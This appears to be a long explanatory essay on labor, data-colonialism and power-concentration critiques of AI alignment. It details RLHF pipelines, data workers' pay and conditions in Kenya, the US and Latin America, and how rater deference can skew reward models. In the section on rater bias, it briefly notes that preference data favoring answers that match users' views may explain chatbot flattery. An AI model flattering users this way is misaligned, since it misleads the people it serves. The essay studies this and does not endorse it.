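# Labor, data-colonialism and concentration critiques of AI, and their place in alignment research

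## What do these three critiques say, and what do they ask of alignment research?

Three critiques of AI concern how companies make and own it. The labor critique is about the people who label, rate and moderate the data behind AI systems, often for low pay and through other firms. The data-colonialism critique holds that companies take text, speech and images from communities on terms the communities did not set. The concentration critique is about the few firms that decide which values widely used models follow. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals, instructions or values that their designers or users intend. All three critiques apply to this research because it depends on human ratings, collected text and written rules of conduct. It is debatable how far alignment researchers have taken up these critiques, compared with the more familiar complaint that models give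 biased answers.

### From a rater's screen to a chatbot

In a recent example, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian retelling of the report, contractors rate four answers on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). The contractors follow instruction guides, one of which calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". They also push the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person.

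The first version of ChatGPT is the clearest example of how ratings shape a public product. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that people it called AI trainers ranked alternative answers by quality, and that it used those rankings to adjust the model. The trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and OpenAI gave this as one reason the released chatbot was "often excessively verbose".

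Each critique starts at a different point on that route. The labor critique starts with the contractors who score the model. One Project Lily contractor in North America reported earning over $50 an hour, according to Punto Informatico, whereas Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for work on the same chatbot. The data-colonialism critique starts with the text, since the model had learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing before any contractor scored it. Users' own chats are now material too, and the setting that makes them eligible for review is on by default for consumer accounts, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. The concentration critique starts with the guide, because somebody decided what counts as appropriately warm and neither the contractors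 nor the users had a say.

### Alignment research and its neighbors

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities both have a stake in these questions. AI safety centers on loss of control over AI systems and on catastrophic harm, and AI ethics on present harms, fairness and accountability. Alignment research has its closest ties to AI safety, but its methods are also used to build ordinary commercial software. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) best shows this double role. It introduced InstructGPT, whose training methods OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. The researchers wanted a product that followed customers' instructions, and they also described their technique as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people.

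Definitions of alignment differ in whose preferences they refer to. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), a critique that draws on ethics and the engineering of safe systems, quotes a typical definition from the technical literature, in which an aligned model behaves in accordance with "human values and preferences". Ouyang and colleagues wrote more carefully that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The three critiques are largely about who belongs to that group, on what terms, and who gave it the job.

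### How a company builds a chatbot

Building a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large collection of articles, books and websites and trains the model to predict the next word or word fragment. This stage takes most of the computing. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total calculation) to pretrain GPT-3, the model underneath InstructGPT, and about 65 for the two later stages of training. A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

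Demonstrations are a first step in that direction. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. The labelers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts from customers and the labelers. The paper thanks the labelers by name, including Alexej Savreux, who has the same surname as the trainer in Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power*. The wage in that title is the starting wage.

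The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so relatively few tasks produce a lot of data. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones a rater would prefer. The chatbot then generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts without human raters. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Labelers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

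Three years earlier, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already bought its human judgments through an outside firm, Scale AI.

AI feedback replaces some human ratings with a model's. A developer can show a model a text and two summaries of it, end the prompt with "Preferred Summary=", and take what the model writes next as its preference. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human ranking. People are still involved. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the researchers measured how often the model's preferences matched human ones, and had human annotators choose between the finished models' answers.

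Written principles guide all the later stages. Human raters use them to decide what to reward, and in AI feedback they become part of the prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model pick the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Such principles leave much open to interpretation, and the people who write them can change their order of priority. OpenAI's researchers told the labelers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

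### The three critiques and their origins

The labor critique grew out of studies of online piecework that people do behind services that customers think are automatic. Critics argue that AI depends on data workers (people paid to produce, label, rate or moderate data used to build or run AI systems), and that the industry keeps these workers out of sight, in insecure work and without a say. Intermediary firms create much of the distance between AI companies and their data workers. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* distinguishes outsourcing companies such as Sama, which employ people to deliver a service, from operations such as Scale AI's Outlier.

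Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, that most people think AI is magic. She wants to know whom she is working for and what she is helping to build, and said data workers might give better feedback if somebody told them. Critics of these labor practices want alignment researchers to treat the terms of rating work as part of their method, which they should report and defend, and to let raters influence what the ratings are for.

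The second critique draws on decolonial theory, which holds that colonial relations of power and knowledge outlived the formal empires. Data colonialism is the thesis that taking data from human life continues colonial appropriation in a new form. On this view, companies treat what people write, say and record as a raw material that is free to collect, and the profit goes elsewhere. Proponents therefore demand authority over the data, not just better representation in it. The most developed version of this demand is Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their lands, languages and knowledge. An alignment researcher who accepted the argument would have to ask whether a community agreed to the use of its text before asking whether the finished model treats that community well.

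The third critique comes from the political economy of monopoly, which studies firms that can dictate terms because they control something others need. Power concentration means a few people or organizations gaining control over economic, political or technical decisions. Critics worry that the few companies able to pay for the largest AI models also write the principles those models follow. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, by Cox's figure, so one company's view of a good answer reaches a great many people. These critics want alignment researchers to explain who has the authority to write, inspect and overturn the principles.

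People often make these arguments together. A central speaker in 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, a report on Kenyan data workers, called Apple, Meta and Google's Gemini "the British imperialist companies of today". The quote applies colonial language to a dispute about work and targets a few dominant firms. The arguments still need separate treatment because a remedy for one can leave the others unaddressed. For example, a company could double its raters' pay while still using people's text without permission and keeping full control over the rules it sets for its models.

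### Outputs and production

Critiques of AI can concern a model's outputs, such as text or decisions biased against a group, or its production, including how it is made, whose labor and data are used, and who controls the process. Tests for bias address only outputs. Ouyang and colleagues used two such tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which check how a model handles sentences for gender stereotypes and a wider range of social stereotypes, respectively.

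Suppose a company builds a model that passes both tests and every other existing bias test. Suppose also that its raters worked through a platform that could close their accounts without explanation, that its fluency in a minority language came from recordings whose speakers had refused permission, and that three executives wrote its principles and can rewrite them overnight. Now suppose a second company builds an identical model, but with secure and well-paid raters, consenting speakers and an elected body in charge of the principles. No test of the models' answers could tell them apart, yet all three critiques apply to the first company and far less to the second.

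In ordinary cases, it is harder to separate how a model is produced from what it outputs. The first ChatGPT was wordy because its trainers preferred wordy answers, and tired or hurried raters might similarly affect a model's outputs. If so, a laboratory that cared only about the quality of its model would still have a reason to care about working conditions. That argument is weaker than the labor critique itself, which would hold even if underpaid raters produced flawless ratings. The concentration critique also involves both production and outputs, because people usually notice who controls a model when it says something they dislike. It remains a critique of production as long as the objection is to who made the decision, whatever the decision was.

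### Three grades of uptake

Uptake means that a critique changes what alignment researchers study, measure or do. The lowest of the three grades, "mentioned", means that researchers are aware of a critique but have not taken it up, as when a paper gives it a sentence in the limitations section. A critique is "studied" when researchers turn it into a question and collect evidence on it, and "acted on" when somebody builds or runs a system differently as a result.

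| Critique | Mentioned | Studied | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs, for comparison | A paper lists bias among known harms | Researchers measure bias with a benchmark | A laboratory changes its data or rating guide to reduce bias |
| Labor | A paper notes that its raters did the work for pay | Researchers test whether pay, pace or instructions alter the ratings | A laboratory changes its contracts or gives data workers a say in the guide |
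| Data colonialism | A paper concedes that its text came from people who never agreed | Researchers trace the text to its sources and their terms | A laboratory asks a community's permission and honors a refusal |
| Concentration | A paper observes that the developer draws the lines | Researchers compare ways for outsiders to set principles | A developer binds itself to principles that outsiders can change |

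The InstructGPT paper illustrates the grades, though a single paper from 2022 cannot represent a whole field. Bias reached the top grade, "acted on", because the researchers cited the literature on it, ran the two tests and told labelers to take biased language into account. The model's results on those tests did not significantly improve, but the grade requires only an attempt to address the problem. Labor barely reached "studied". In a voluntary survey, 19 labelers answered questions about their work, including whether the pay was fair (most agreed that it was), but the survey did not examine whether the terms of the work shaped the ratings. Concentration was only "mentioned", in a remark that a company controlling all access to its model centralizes power because it alone decides which uses to allow.

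The top grade depends partly on why a laboratory made a change. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report that laboratories switch from human ratings to AI feedback for reasons of cost and scale. The switch also means fewer people are needed for repetitive work, so it could be mistaken for a response to the labor critique, but a data worker who loses the task gains neither pay nor a say. A change like this counts as uptake only if there is some sign that the critique helped bring it about, such as a stated reason, a citation or a consultation with the people concerned.

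## Who does the human work behind aligned models, and on what terms?

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually work through an outsourcing firm or task platform that recruits them, pays them and can end their work. AI companies rarely say which firms or platforms they use, so outsiders know about the work mainly from leaked documents, workers' accounts and a few small surveys.

### From AI company to worker

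Silva's report *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research center SOMO in March 2026, linked Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon had the most, with 18, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. Silva worked from media reports, trade union statements and company publications, and calls the resulting map "likely incomplete". She also cites a figure from the business database Crunchbase of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, which covers the whole trade and not just the firms she could connect to the five buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the five, so the map is a better guide to the industry than to the suppliers of any particular alignment team.

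Rating work can pass through several companies. According to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Those firms often hire raters as temporary staff without paid holidays, or as contractors with neither paid holidays nor sick pay.

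Workers at an outsourcing firm such as Sama typically come to an office, report to supervisors and earn a salary. According to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency, this arrangement gives workers clearer channels of communication and colleagues to turn to. It also exposes them to rigid schedules, cameras and software that flags every pause. Many contracts run for less than six months, and some Kenyan employers let them expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits.

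Workers on platforms such as Scale AI's Remotasks are independent contractors. They log in from home, take a task if one is available, and earn money for it only if the client approves the result. Platforms can also suspend accounts, often automatically. In a survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% had been suspended, and most of those had no pay during the suspension. One former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform waited three months before a friendly manager restored the account, and concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension.

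This contrast is useful, but firms do not always fit it. Silva, for example, lists Appen as an outsourcing company, while GIZ lists it as a platform. Formal employment does not guarantee better pay. In the American survey, independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour and part-time employees $14.60, although the contractors did more unpaid training.

AI companies have told courts that the intermediary is the employer and is therefore responsible. GIZ (2026), a companion report, argues that outsourcing separates profit from legal liability. The buyers still have considerable influence over working conditions, because a single client may provide 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue, by Silva's figures. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after American raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour.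 Google said it wanted to be more efficient. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and the number of contractors who lost work is not publicly known.

Some buyers have closer ties to the workers or their employers. Sama employed a Kenyan worker, whom Tech Policy Press calls Grace, until Meta ended its contract with Sama in spring 2026. But she used Meta's software all night, and Meta's system recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks. Meta also bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Amazon recommends data-labeling vendors to its cloud customers after checking the vendors' cybersecurity, but Silva found no sign that it checks their labor conditions. Amazon told her that its supply chain standards apply to every supplier and require safe working conditions.

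### OpenAI and Sama in Kenya

This work came to wide attention through a case from 2021 and 2022, which Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees. OpenAI needed labeled examples to train software to detect violent, hateful and sexually abusive text. From November 2021, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labeled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

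OpenAI confirmed that the detector was built into ChatGPT and that the work helped clean the data used to train such tools. By Perrigo's account, the teams labeled text for a filter and did not rank the chatbot's answers, so this was not RLHF. It is still part of the human work behind an aligned model, because the filter helped make ChatGPT fit for public release.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most labelers were junior staff, called agents, who earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Senior workers who checked the labels could earn up to $2. An agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, with a bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. Sama gave a higher range, from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs earned the top rate. It added that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure,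 benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

The project was small, with three contracts worth about $200,000 according to the documents and about $150,000 according to OpenAI. OpenAI never paid the full amount because Sama pulled out early.

Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 to well over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70. All four employees told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse. They said counseling was rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse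 material without penalty.

The evidence for the pay is stronger than the evidence for the harm, because payslips and contracts support the wage figures, while the account of harm rests on the testimony of four people. Their testimony establishes that the work seriously affected some staff, but not how many of the other thirty or so had the same experience.

Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said OpenAI had asked, in a separate pilot, for images in illegal categories; OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Employees said their managers blamed an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Managers said they wanted to spare staff such content, and one worker recalled replying that "for us,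 it was a way to provide for our families". Ending harmful work protects workers only if they can move to comparable work.

### What surveys and interviews have found since

In the most detailed recent survey, AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected answers from 160 US data workers at 28 vendors between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 at length. The respondents included search raters, AI trainers and people who evaluate language models. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

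Most respondents (70%) said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, but 62% said it offered no mental health services. A Telus worker described watching videos of people dying and animals being tortured, and feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Still, many respondents valued setting their own hours and working from home, especially those with disabilities or small children, and wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

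The researchers found the 160 respondents through a union, social media and worker networks. Workers with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and a union that organizes data workers has an interest in the result, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. But the survey does show that insecure, low-paid data work exists in a rich country, which the Kenyan case could not show.

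GIZ's report on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia draws on interviews with 38 experts, three consultations and a review of existing studies and journalism, all conducted by Aapti's researchers, rather than a survey of workers. The experts, who included organizers, academics and former content moderators, spoke of anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Participants said that in Indonesia, wellness breaks counted against workers' productivity scores or had to be made up in unpaid overtime. Non-disclosure agreements added to the strain because some workers felt unable to tell even friends or a therapist what they had seen. The consultations are good evidence of how such harm arises and why it goes unreported, but they don't show how common it is. Much of the detail also concerns social media moderation, which exposes workers to more graphic material than rating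 a chatbot's tone does.

The evidence from Latin America is much thinner. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) studied how data work fits around unpaid care, and surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025. Women in the sample complained most often of low pay and missing benefits, followed by irregular work. Half of the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Mushro reports that 68.8% of respondents were women, which is impossible with 30 people, so some of her percentages must use a different base, which she does not give. She is also affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company. Her study is best read as a source of leads for further research on women's data work, particularly that of mothers who check a dashboard between other duties, starting before dawn.

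Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, grades platforms out of ten on whether they meet minimum standards of pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In its 2023 ratings, it gave Appen three points, Clickworker and Scale AI's Remotasks one each, and Amazon Mechanical Turk none. Fairwork (2025) graded 16 platforms on the same five principles. According to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour*, only four of them could show that workers consistently earn the local minimum wage after costs. Of more than 750 workers surveyed for the ratings, 31% had at some point not been paid for their work.

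Fairwork gives a platform a point only where it finds verifiable evidence that the platform meets the standard, so a missing point may mean bad conditions or just a lack of evidence. Scale AI told Silva that the evaluation "remains overly subjective in key areas". The 2025 ratings also include general freelancing sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, where many people do work unrelated to AI.

### What nobody has counted

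Nobody knows how many data workers there are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the makers of the largest general-purpose models rely on "likely tens of thousands", but say the exact number can't be determined from public data. GIZ writes of millions of workers behind AI systems as a whole. Amazon has advertised a workforce of over 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk alone, though people registered on a platform may not be working there. These figures are for different groups, and none is a count of only the people who rate answers for alignment.

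Without a count of the workforce, researchers have no list from which to draw a representative sample, so typical pay and the share of workers who become ill from what they read or watch are unknown. The American survey measured access to counseling and collected accounts of distress, but it did not diagnose workers. Some researchers have found ways around company secrecy. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), a study of moderation and labeling across the continent, combined questionnaires with data that workers obtained by using their legal right to request what companies held about them. This method can reveal who works for whom, but only for people willing to make the request.

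### The work in 2026

Employers now look for more expertise than they did in 2022. Mushro traces the change to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model seemed to need less training data than its rivals, but of higher quality. Annotation companies began to seek doctors, programmers and people with PhDs who could write out chains of reasoning, and promised them higher pay. The Project Lily contractor's wage of over $50 an hour suggests that some workers do receive it. Meanwhile, users of Outlier's Spanish-language forum were asking whether any projects were still active.

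Workers with degrees are not always paid the higher rate. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had advertised for biology experts but gave them the same work as everyone else, apart from one task. The worker expected the same pay whatever the team did.

Other workers now sell recordings of their own lives. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people who wear a camera during their daily routine and sell the footage of their homes. Developers could use such footage to teach robots household tasks, but sellers often do not know who is buying it. An earlier project offered workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico $2 to $20 for a set of ten videos of children blowing out candles or kicking a ball. These workers give up privacy as well as time, and an hourly wage does not account for the lost privacy.

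Better-paid specialist work has so far not replaced the older kind. In research from 2023 and 2024, Dias found Brazilians checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, including some about politics and catastrophic floods. They had about 90 seconds for each post and earned $3.50 for completing 40 in an hour, though they were not always paid. Grace's job at Sama, which included training the AI in Meta's camera glasses, paid 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax in 2026.

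### Low pay by local standards

Intermediaries object that outsiders judge their wages by American prices. The objection is reasonable, because $2 buys far more in Nairobi than in San Francisco, and a job that looks exploitative from abroad may be better than anything else nearby. Appen told Silva that new rates give every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said its safeguards keep earnings at or above the minimum. Sama has claimed that it helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

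The Kenyan figures only partly support it. Kenya had no universal minimum wage in 2022, so Perrigo used the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour. Agents on the OpenAI project took home $1.32 to $1.44, and the bottom of the range Sama gave, $1.46, was also below that minimum. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sama, because its workers' figures are after tax and legal minimums normally apply before tax. Adding the tax back could lift some agents above the minimum. Their pay would still have been close to the minimum for ordinary office work, and more than a quarter of an agent's pay before commission was a bonus for reading explicit material.

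Four years later, Grace's salary was not obviously better, though she had been with the company for more than ten years. It came to about $1.30 an hour before tax, assuming 22 eight-hour shifts a month. She told Tech Policy Press that "at least you're not totally broke".

The same test can be applied in the United States, where Kirn Gill II, a rater for Google's products, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state minimum was $13.75. But an hourly rate overstates earnings in a job with a lot of unpaid waiting. Someone who earns $15 for each of 29 paid hours and waits another eight without pay makes less than $12 for each hour at the computer. Of the 22 people in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey who had done this calculation for themselves, 16 believed their pay had at some point fallen below the minimum wage.

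A legal minimum wage can also be a poor measure of what people need to live. Mushro puts Venezuela's minimum wage at $2.40 an hour, which is implausibly high for a country where inflation has wiped out the value of official wages. If the true figure is far lower, a platform could easily pay more than that and still leave workers poor. A living wage, meaning enough to cover basic needs, is a higher standard. Of the four intermediaries on Silva's list that Fairwork had assessed, two guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage.

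Pay differences between countries raise a separate question about fairness. GIZ contrasts the Kenyan rate with the roughly $15 that American contractors earned on ChatGPT, and describes the Kenyans as doing "similar work". The comparison is loose, because the Kenyan figure is after tax and the Kenyan task was labeling abuse for a filter. Dias found a clearer example in a project that bought photographs and short videos of people's identity documents. For the same set of files, it offered $25 to Americans, $9 to Brazilians and $7 to Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans. Local prices may explain why people accept the lower offers, but they are not evidence that the files are worth less to the buyer or that a Mexican takes a smaller risk by handing over a passport.

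## Do working conditions change what a model learns?

Working conditions change what a model learns if they change which answers raters choose. The mathematics of RLHF shows fairly clearly how a change in those choices affects a model, but it is much less clear whether poor conditions change the choices, because there is little direct research on the people who rate chatbot answers.

### From choices to rewards

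In the simplest form of the task, a rater picks the better of two answers, A and B. Developers usually assume that the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, links these picks to the reward model's scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers, and the probability that A wins depends only on the gap between them, rA − rB. When the gap is zero, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. As it grows, the probability that A wins approaches 1. Developers see the picks but not the rewards, so training estimates the rewards from the picks. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap that fits best is ln(p / (1 − p)).

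Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The learned reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in A's favor. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), training in the ideal case multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from its starting point. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.2, it ends up giving A about 88% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

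The example is simpler than a real system. It allows only two possible answers, while a real reward model has to fit many pairs at once and will miss some of them. Real training also stops short of the ideal. The example still shows which way ratings push a model and how a weak penalty magnifies their effect.

### When raters guess what the client wants

Now suppose half of all raters choose B because they think the client wants it, whichever answer they prefer. The other half still split 60 to 40 in favor of A. A now wins only 30% of comparisons, and the gap becomes ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. Because the gap is negative, training steers the chatbot toward B, even though most raters would have chosen A freely.

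| How the raters behave | A wins | Learned gap | Chatbot gives A (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judge for themselves | 60% | +0.41 | 88% |
| Half pick at random | 55% | +0.20 | 73% |
| Half pick B for the client | 30% | −0.85 | 1% |

Random picks, such as those of a rater too tired to read, weaken the preference for A but do not reverse it. Picks biased in one direction can reverse it, and collecting more of them does not correct the bias. Even a small bias matters if it recurs across many prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving A's share from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap, which in this example would raise the chatbot's use of A from 50% to about 65%.

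A company cannot tell from the ratings alone what happened, because A would also win 30% of the time if 70% of raters sincerely preferred B. Checking whether raters agree with each other does not help either. Two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time when everyone judges honestly and 58% of the time when half of them are guessing, so the worse data looks slightly more reliable. For comparison, Anthropic's researchers found 63% agreement in an early project, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

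Preferences shared by raters seem to have shaped real models, as with the wordiness of the first ChatGPT. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite research on existing preference data in which people favored answers that matched a user's views, which may help explain why chatbots flatter. Neither example involves bad working conditions, but both suggest that a bias in the ratings can carry over into the trained model.

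### Pressures on the rater

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) gives the fullest account of why workers might defer to a client. A dispositif, in Michel Foucault's philosophy, is a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates. Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, which they call Alamo. They collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients.

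The instructions had already settled many questions of judgment. In one task, workers had to sort faces into racial groups based on American usage, which made little sense to many of the Latin Americans doing it. Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts in another task, said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. He said the client would mark his work as wrong if he disagreed.

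Workers lost money when their work was rejected. Some instructions included a warning that low-quality answers would lead to a ban and no pay. Clients called an answer "accurate" if it matched their own. To measure accuracy, the platforms repeated items to see if workers were consistent, compared their answers with ones already labeled, and treated the most common answer as correct. The last check would penalize the honest raters who choose A in the example above, because they are in the minority. Workers responded by writing guides in Spanish that helped their peers stay close to the majority. The guides protected people's income, but they could also spread one person's guess about what the client wanted to hundreds of others.

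Banned workers could also lose money they had already earned, because the platforms paid out only above a threshold of $5 to $12. Juan, one of the workers, lost his account without explanation despite his high accuracy. He believed even asking about it in the platform's chat channel would get a person banned. Olivia, who has diabetes and pays for her own insulin, said she could not risk losing the work. People in her position have good reason not to tell a client that its categories are wrong.

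Workers at Alamo faced milder pressure because they had salaries and could ask a team leader questions. But managers still encouraged them to think about "what the client might want". Most workers said that when unsure, they would go with the client's interpretation, because the client knew what the system was for and how it would make money.

Time pressure probably has a different effect, because a worker in a hurry is more likely to give a careless answer than one that favors the client. Careless answers mostly weaken the signal, but they can still create a bias if everyone takes the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. Miceli and Posada found timers and scores built into the screens workers used, even for tasks that required their judgment.

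Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two annotation centers in India and saw how clients control working time. One of the researchers spent 160 hours there in the summer of 2022, sitting with eight teams and talking to 30 annotators and to their managers. On one project, nearly 100 people checked bills from an automated shop checkout, mostly for stores in richer countries. Every week the client decided how many people it needed on each shift, and the night shift was often the largest because it coincided with busy shopping hours in North America. Managers sent the client a daily table of tasks finished and hours worked. When the software failed for three hours, they noted it in one line below the table.

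The researchers argue that this constant counting leaves workers little room for discretion, because clients decide what to count and careful thought is not included. They did not measure whether this made the labels worse. Most of the tasks they studied had a right answer, such as which items a shopper had picked up, so quotas may do more or less damage when people rate a chatbot's tone or ethics.

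### Is deference a distortion?

An AI company could reply that it wants raters to think like the client. In a passage about InstructGPT quoted by *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that "we are aligning to our preferences", because they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also chose labelers partly for agreeing with them, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. The paper calls this the extension model, in which raters extend the judgment of the system's designers.

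Under the extension model, a rater who correctly guesses what the client wants is doing the job well. Wrong guesses cause the harm, and they are more likely when workers cannot ask questions. InstructGPT's labelers could ask in the chat room, whereas Juan thought he could lose his account for asking. Guessing is a more serious problem when a company describes the result as "human preferences". A model trained on the guesses reflects what raters imagine the company wants, but the public may think it reflects what people in general consider good.

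Vague criteria leave workers more room for guessing. Researchers at Anthropic once wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", according to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who worry that this produces inconsistent standards. Letting workers interpret the terms could equally reveal their own views, but only if they believe nobody will punish them for an unexpected answer.

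Miceli and Posada argue from their fieldwork that a client's instructions carry the client's own bias, and that poverty and insecurity stop workers from correcting it. For example, one client's guide for labeling street scenes initially had no category for people lying on the ground or on benches, which could be a dangerous omission for a self-driving car. Miceli and Posada think workers who understood the purpose of a task and felt free to question it would catch more of these errors, whereas much research on data quality treats workers as a source of bias that tight instructions should control.

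This is a convincing account of why workers obey, but it is weaker evidence that obedience makes data worse. The fieldwork predates ChatGPT and mostly covered images, search results and moderation. The clients interviewed said that outsourcing firms delivered better data than cheaper platforms. But those firms also kept the same teams throughout a project and let clients talk to managers, so pay and job security might explain little of the difference.

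### What experiments have found

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, directly tested the effects of instructions and pay. They recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through the research platform Prolific and asked each to label the same 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible to a wheelchair user. They randomly assigned each person to one of three sets of instructions. One group had detailed rules, such as a maximum doorstep height of 2 cm and a handrail on any ramp. A second group had an incomplete version of the rules, and a third had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user could enter without help. Half the people in each group could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

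Clear rules made a large difference. People given the full rules labeled 85.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.8% for those given incomplete rules and 74.9% for those given the general standard. They also found the task easier, reporting trouble with an average of 14 photographs rather than 18. The bonus had a much smaller effect. Accuracy was 80.1% among people offered it and 78.2% among the rest. The difference was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% when offered the bonus. People offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph.

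These results are less informative about RLHF than the subtitle's claim that "higher pay" improves performance might suggest. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so the study did not test whether a better basic wage or a more secure job improves the work. It is also unclear how well the comparison group was paid, because the paper describes the base payment of £4.50 as an hourly rate in one place and as the fee for the whole task elsewhere. The task took less than five minutes on average.

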